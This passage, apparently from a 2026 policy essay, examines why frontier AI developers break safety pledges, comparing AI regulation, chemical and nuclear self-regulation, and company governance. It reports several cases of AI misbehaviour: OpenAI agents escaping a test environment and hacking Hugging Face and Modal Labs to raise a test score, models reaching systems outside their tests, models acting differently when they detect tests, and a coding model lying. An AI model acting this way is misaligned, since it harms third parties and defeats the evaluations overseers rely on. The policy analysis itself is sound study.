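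But cost cannot explain why several signatories never published a framework, which a small team could write in a few months. Many of the companies that failed to keep pledges that took little work were some way behind the leading developers and attracted less scrutiny. They may have concluded that nobody would notice or respond, as the weak-enforcement explanation would predict.

Vague wording mainly makes it harder to prove that a company has broken a promise. Critics could check Grok Code Fast 1's score against a limit of 50%, but they could not check a promise to act "as appropriate" in the same way. A company that wants to avoid accusations therefore has a reason to remove numbers from its framework, as Google DeepMind did when it dropped the reference to doubling. A count of proven breaches alone could make the companies with the vaguest frameworks appear to have the best records.

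The disputed cases cannot show how often companies break their promises, because watchdogs look for failures and focus mostly on famous companies. For a fairer test, researchers could list every pledge due in a given year and rate how precisely each is worded and how much the company would give up by keeping it, before checking what happened to it. They could then see whether, among equally precise pledges, companies more often break those that require greater sacrifices. They would still need access to internal records for promises about security and testing, which a company can break without leaving any public trace.

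## Do penalties and outside checks change what companies do?

If developers break or drop their pledges because they face no consequences for doing so, penalties and inspections should change their behavior. But California's SB 53, which penalizes frontier developers for ignoring their own safety frameworks, took effect only in January 2026. Researchers have studied other industries that have regulated themselves for decades, some with inspectors and penalties and some without.

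### The chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that all members had to adopt.

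Like today's AI safety frameworks, Responsible Care left the most important decisions to each company. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but they chose how much to cut and how, so even using less office paper could count. They graded their own progress every year, and the program didn't require outsiders to check the grades. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it never did in the program's first decade.

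King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program made its members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By the end, 160 of the companies were members, and the rest served as a comparison group. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest.

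Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and some branches of the industry are dirtier than others. King and Lenox therefore compared each plant's weighted emissions, E, with what they would expect from a plant with the same number of employees, s, in the same branch and year. In outline,

relative emissions = E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

where α, β₁ and β₂ come from fitting a curve to all the plants in that branch. A positive result means that a plant is dirtier than its size and products would suggest.

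By this measure, dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That stricter test depends mostly on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

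The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it. They also warn that shared standards can act as a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies look alike once they have all signed the same code.

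The program later became stricter. A defender told the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 the association had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program that outsiders verified (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

### The nuclear industry

American nuclear operators set up a much more demanding scheme in December 1979, after that year's partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects their plants. About thirty years later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

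At that time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the 20 or so members of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown).

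Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The operators' mutual insurance company also saw the grades and charged less to insure plants with better ones. An operator that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage.

INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors found pervasive safety problems from 1984 on, including employees asleep on the job. After letters, meetings and extra inspections, INPO was still not satisfied that the owner was fixing the problems. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several executives eventually lost their jobs.

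Safety and reliability improved a great deal after INPO began work. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. But since INPO inspected every operator, there was no comparison group like the one for Responsible Care. New government rules and the operators' growing experience could account for some of the improvement.

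People also disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private criticism from peers, rather than penalties or federal authority. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The book's title refers to the operators' shared fear that one company's accident could ruin them all. But King and Lenox point out that Rees also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish any operator that took advantage of the others. Peach Bottom supports this view, since the plant shut down only when the regulator ordered it to.

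King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's work and have no stake in the result. INPO only partly fits this description, because the industry pays for it and supplies many of its inspectors. INPO also keeps its findings from the public. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* describes a review of 56 INPO reports by the campaign group Public Citizen, which accused the NRC of failing to deal with the problems described in those reports.

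AI developers would find a similar scheme harder to run. James Ellis, who headed INPO, said his industry was unusual. A single accident had transformed it, the utilities competed relatively little because they served different regions, and they used essentially identical technology with no trade secrets to protect. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Competition law may also limit how far they can punish each other.

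### When do regulators make self-regulation work?

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the effect of government oversight in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They followed American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that committed to policing themselves improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had poor records.

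Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises something only to escape a penalty may stop trying once the threat has passed. For AI, this suggests that frequent inspections could do more good than threatening a company until it publishes a framework. But most of these facilities already faced real penalties under ordinary environmental laws, so the study doesn't show that inspections would work without penalties.

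### Policy without practice, and practice without effect

Sociologists call it decoupling when a formal policy has little effect on an organization's daily work or its stated goal. In a classic 1977 article, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt policies because the people around them expect it, then keep those policies separate from the work itself. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since managers may sincerely want the policy but leave everyone's deadlines and incentives unchanged.

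Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between policy and practice. They think a gap between means and ends, where an organization does everything its policy requires but the work does little to achieve the goal, has become more common and more important. King and Lenox's data cannot show which gap explains the chemical industry's results. Members may have ignored the codes, or followed codes that did little to reduce emissions.

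Both gaps can occur in AI. xAI released a coding model that lied more often than the company's own framework allowed, which looks like a gap between policy and practice. Anthropic ran its biological tests as promised, but the results did not settle whether a model was dangerous. The problem may grow as models improve. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models can detect tests and behave differently during them. An inspector could then confirm that a company had run every test without learning how the model behaves in ordinary use.

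Fining companies that skip tests does not make the tests more informative. Bromley and Powell predict that organizations unsure whether their methods work will become more complicated, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years, and Karnofsky has complained that impossible targets wasted people's effort. But one would also expect a company that is learning about a new danger to revise its policy often.

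### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the company's own use of its models. Large developers must also publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents to the state.

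*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know the most about their technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards but gives officials ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

The first version of the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, went further and would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December only after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The revised law takes effect in January 2027.

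The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign.

| Law | Main duties | Who can penalize a developer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
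| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |

None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. The European code comes closest, because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developer writes the criteria for that judgement, much as under the Seoul commitments. But the developer's judgement is not always final, because the Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing.

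A company could therefore obey all three laws and still double its models' abilities every few months. A lack of penalties may explain why developers neglect some of their promises, but it doesn't explain their speed well. To slow them down, a government would have to enforce a rule that takes time to satisfy, such as a ban on releasing a model until an outside body has approved its safeguards.

### Are the penalties large enough?

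A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose. Its expected loss is roughly

p × (F + L)

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, F is the fine, and L is everything else it would lose, such as customers or legal fees. Suppose that skipping a promised test lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, and that it has a 20% chance of getting caught. If L is zero, a $1 million fine creates an expected loss of only $200,000. The fine would have to be $250 million to remove the incentive.

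With revenue of $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 11 minutes. A European fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1.4 billion. Even with a 20% chance of punishment, the expected loss would be more than $280 million, easily outweighing the gain in the example.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments to the state's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models from the public, although the state still receives confidential summaries. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that finds a violation has to persuade the state to act.

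Employees are the most likely to know what happens inside a company. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers or violations, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that those employees can sue over retaliation. But the late amendments removed contractors from this protection, and Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that they also narrowed which employees qualify. These changes reduce p as well as F, because an insider with no protection has less reason to speak up.

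Rost argues that holding anyone accountable requires an independent body that can see what they do, require them to justify it, and impose consequences. He rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on all three conditions, since the regulator reviews products before sale and can withdraw them. Of the six systems he compares, he rates the developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design. These ratings are one person's judgement, but the comparison with medical devices shows that SB 53 mostly lacks a way for officials to examine a model before its release and block it.

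Officials who can do that are also hard to find. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI. INPO avoided a shortage of experts by matching the industry's salaries, which few governments can do.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53, California's AI safety law, faced its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the attack fell outside the law and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind it, considers this gap a mistake. Late amendments had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. As a result, a company may not have to report a model that escapes and breaks into another company's systems without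 injuring anyone, even though the incident could be an important warning.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation anyway in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He announced a lawsuit on 15 November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint seeks civil penalties and an injunction. An injunction could matter more than any fine under SB 53, because a court can order a company to change how it tests its models.

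The case does not yet show that legal pressure changes OpenAI's behavior. The company was already under investigation when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but the attack itself may have made it more cautious. SB 53 would allow a fine of at most $3 million if a court found that OpenAI had broken its own framework by leaving risk tiers out of three safety reports and counted each report as one violation. Statistics on compliance will take longer, because the state's first annual reports under the law are due from January 2027, according to ZwillGen.

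### What federal pressure has done

Outside pressure can delay a release more directly than a fine for breaking a framework can. The 30-day testing period the president requested in June 2026 was voluntary, but a company that depends on government contracts or goodwill has reasons to agree to such a request that it doesn't have for keeping its own pledges.

A fixed waiting period delays each model without slowing the rate of progress. Under a 30-day wait, a company that finishes a new model every two months can still release one every two months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that wait would make the horizon of the best public model at any moment about 17% shorter, and a 90-day wait would make it about 43% shorter. The company could keep training better models and using them internally during the wait. A testing period would slow development only if the government could extend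 it when a model failed, or if it applied before training or internal use.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even a severe penalty does not guarantee that a company will comply. Anthropic was defending restrictions that the government wanted to remove, so the case is weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety rule. But anyone who simply compared profits and fines would have wrongly predicted that Anthropic would comply.

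### Does legal force make companies promise less?

SB 53 makes companies' safety frameworks binding, so a company with an ambitious framework has more ways to break the law than a company with a vague one. Critics of such laws worry that companies' lawyers will remove every promise the law does not require, leaving the public with weaker commitments than before.

Anthropic's separate compliance framework supports this concern because it kept the company's more detailed policy outside the law's reach. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

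But OpenAI's compliance framework covers loss of human control, which its voluntary assessments leave out, so SB 53 seems to have led the company to promise more in this respect. Legal liability also cannot explain much of the earlier weakening of safety commitments, such as OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which came about five months before SB 53 became law.

If a fine equal to a few minutes' revenue is too small to make a company keep its promises, it should also be too small to stop the company from making them. Companies probably worry more about an investigation, embarrassing documents, or a finding that people could use against them in other lawsuits. If so, SB 53 may deter violations better than its fines alone would, but it may also give companies more reason to promise little.

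Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to include certain tests and safeguards. Companies would then gain less from vague promises, but officials would have to decide which tests reveal danger, which developers themselves have not settled.

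## Do investors and company structure decide when safety and growth conflict?

A law can punish a company for ignoring its safety framework, but people inside the company decide whether to follow it. The other explanations mostly treat a developer as a single decision-maker that promises caution and then hurries. The explanation that stresses investors and company structure says that safety and policy staff write the pledges, while executives choose release dates and use investors' money to sign contracts for computing power. Even if everyone is sincere, the company will speed up when the people who want speed have more power.

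This is one way a formal policy can become decoupled from daily work. If this explanation is right, pledges are likely to be weakest where keeping them requires something from another department, such as a later launch or a share of the computing power. A developer is also likely to change its behavior when power shifts within the company, even if its rivals and the law stay the same.

### Who can stop a release?

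At all three leading developers, executives make the first decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a group of safety staff advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides and may accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, and the founders of its parent company, Alphabet, control a majority of shareholder votes.

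| Company | Who decides on a release | Who could overrule them | Who chooses the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive, with advice from safety staff | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of seats, the co-founders for the rest |
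| Google DeepMind | Executives, with advice from internal councils | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its founders |

Anthropic's trust is the most unusual of these arrangements. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue a public mission alongside profit, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because the legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. It therefore gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect directors. The trustees do not vote on individual models, so they could stop a release only through the directors they chose.

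Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment two months earlier, so that decision doesn't show how a board with a trust-appointed majority would act. The essay *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls both the board and the trust weak and open to influence from investors. The current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

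### OpenAI's board fires Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had no legal duty to make money for investors. Altman returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker (2026) calls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

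More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but it would have controlled very little if the staff had left.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because the board was not trying to stop a particular model. An independent review concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board could not have overseen safety properly, whatever its powers. Altman had also objected to *Decoding Intentions*,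 the report in which Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back Claude.

### The promised computing power

OpenAI's treatment of its own safety researchers is a more direct test. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never come close to providing the 20%.

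The promise was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. After two years, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only about 2% of the total. The team still could not get the computing it wanted, because it had to ask people with other priorities. OpenAI could have argued that it had four years to deliver, but that argument became much weaker once it disbanded the team.

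In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests of its new model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

These events suggest that employees have power mainly when they can threaten to leave together. In 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to quit in support of its chief executive. The safety researchers who left in 2024 were far fewer, and OpenAI could carry on without them. Leike was able to continue his research at Anthropic, but he could no longer argue for it inside OpenAI.

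### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI originally limited how much profit its investors could make, which became a problem when it needed tens of billions of dollars. In December 2024 it proposed a conventional structure in which the nonprofit would lose control of the company. The following March, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

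In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). It had been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the change. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, investors received ordinary shares with no limit on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

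The agreement with the attorneys general requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. It also confirms that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. So investors got the financial terms they wanted, while officials with legal power over the deal preserved some protection for safety. That protection may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure was making it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

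OpenAI's foundation also has mixed incentives. It received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth some $130 billion, so it benefits greatly from OpenAI's growth even though it may have to slow the company down. When the restructuring closed, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company. Anthropic's trustees have less reason to favor growth, because the trust's special share gives it votes but no claim on profits.

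### OpenAI postpones its share listing

In January 2026 OpenAI was reportedly hurrying to go public by the end of the year, ahead of Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*). By June Altman was less definite, telling employees that progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. In September he ruled out a listing that year, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

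OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to delay going public. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* lists among them volatile markets, the weak performance of SpaceX's newly listed shares, heavy losses and stalled growth in ChatGPT's users. Not every investor wanted the delay. SoftBank had been counting on a quick payoff, and its shares fell 13% on the news.

A private company has no quarterly reports or public shareholders to deal with, but it still needs money. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 and another $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune. A private company losing this much has to keep persuading investors to fund it. Altman's safety explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI stayed private even after investors offered the valuation he wanted.

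### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, began trading on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

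Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests with its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors have little power to object. A single "Class F" share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), so public shareholders generally cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, hold non-voting shares.

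Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. The public would bear any losses that neither insurers nor the company could pay. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

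In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to the public. The November IPO showed little sign of this. The offer price was above the expected range, and the shares opened 34% above that. Buyers may have accepted that Anthropic would sometimes sacrifice profits, or expected such sacrifices to be small.

### What would a pause cost?

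A developer has to order computing power years before it knows how much its customers will want. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations by 10 November 2026, mostly for computing. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year from 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. It may have to pay for some capacity it doesn't use. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

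Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can stop with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

How long it could afford a pause is roughly

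cash ÷ (monthly obligations − monthly revenue)

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The obligations average $5.9 billion a month in the first year, so if revenue stopped growing, the gap would be only $0.3 billion a month. After that, the obligations average about $9.8 billion a month, which would widen the gap to $4.2 billion. With flat revenue, the cash would last about three and a half years. If Anthropic lost half its revenue when the pause began, the cash would last about two years. These estimates leave out salaries and other costs, but also the money from the share sale.

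A pause of several months would therefore not ruin Anthropic, though an open-ended one could. Its share price might fall sooner. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if they expect a lot more growth. Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in shares.

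The contracts also show why control over individual releases may not give anyone control over the pace of development. A company that commits to buying computing power through the 2030s is counting on years of growth, long before a safety committee sees the models those computers will train. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it can pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. That financial margin could also help fund a pause, if the company doesn't spend it on growth first.

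### Can money buy caution?

Developers can reply that revenue makes them safer because it pays for research and makes them less dependent on investors. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That income makes it easier for Anthropic than for OpenAI to refuse an investor's demand. Anthropic's commitments also require it to pay for computers, but don't require it to use them to make AI more capable. In the same six months, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. During a pause, it could use some of that research capacity for safety.

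The legal structure also helps. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could hold back a profitable model without having to show that this would eventually make shareholders richer.

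But the law mostly permits this choice without requiring it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the different interests, so people whom the company's AI might harm cannot. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

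Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models eleven days after its shares began trading, and its public shareholders had no vote that could have prevented this. The pause is evidence against a simple version of the claim that investors decide. Anthropic can still sell its existing models, though, so the evidence would be stronger if it kept the pause going after customers started to leave.

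Google DeepMind depends much less on new investors than OpenAI does, because its parent company, Alphabet, has a hugely profitable advertising business. If the need for outside money were the main cause of speed, Google DeepMind should be noticeably slower, but its Gemini 3 model alarmed OpenAI enough for Altman to declare a "code red". Fortune reports that OpenAI concentrated on improving its models for eight weeks and postponed work on advertising and online shopping. It put off projects that could have brought in money in order to keep up with a rival. Investors may have approved, since falling behind would have hurt them too, but the immediate pressure came from competition.

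### Structure or personalities?

Altman led OpenAI both when it reportedly rushed GPT-4o's tests in 2024 and when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 for failing its tests, so his personality alone cannot explain both decisions. The restructuring happened between them, but so did the attack on Hugging Face and a state investigation, so the restructuring may not have caused the later decision.

OpenAI's board crisis is better evidence that people can matter more than formal powers. The directors had about as much legal authority as a board can have, but they told staff little about why they had used it. Under the same rules, a board that explained itself better or faced a less popular chief executive might have won.

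Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, his supporters might be able to use that power instead of threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did. Fortune had reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could also end the trust.

The co-founders also have reason to care about the share price. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The pledge reduces their personal gain from growth, but a founder who wants to fund good causes may still care a great deal about how much they can give.

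A serious disagreement among the seven could shift power to investors. If most of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. The trust's right to elect most of the board has no expiry date, so the trustees' views on when to stop a model could eventually matter much more than they do now.

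## What happened when rival developers all called for a slowdown?

Who holds power inside a company matters most when the company can choose its speed. The leading American developers seemed to have that choice in the second half of 2026, because their heads all said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. If each company had been racing only because the others were, this was the best chance so far to stop racing. The measurements available by early December show no slowdown, but most of them cover the months before those statements.

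### From the first call to the White House

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a way to coordinate a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, Anthropic's models were writing more than 80% of its code. The company warned in *When AI builds itself* that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

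Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favored a pause only if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. Anthropic also wanted credible proof that they had slowed down, and mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in.

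OpenAI had published a different view the day before, writing that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments had to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The principle is reasonable, but it also gives a company a reason to keep going until a government acts.

OpenAI's position changed after its agents attacked other companies. On 21 July it disclosed that they had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two businesses, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and Meta also reported models that had reached systems outside their tests. Axios reported that Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, but not how long the pause lasted or which models it affected. Altman also said OpenAI had helped to word that summer's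 petition by employees of frontier developers. The petition asked the US government to support an international system for limiting the pace of AI development, and stated that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, without halting training. Amodei proposed three steps:

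1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

He expected the third step to be the hardest, and divided it into levels. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

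His rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Late that night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the calls would be another attempt at regulatory capture or a stunt for the elections.

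The government's response came on 29 September, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models' abilities and behavior during training and use
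- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The same day, OpenAI announced several products meant to make AI more capable and independent in everyday life.

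### What each company promised to do alone

The companies agreed about the direction, but few of them committed to anything that would slow them down.

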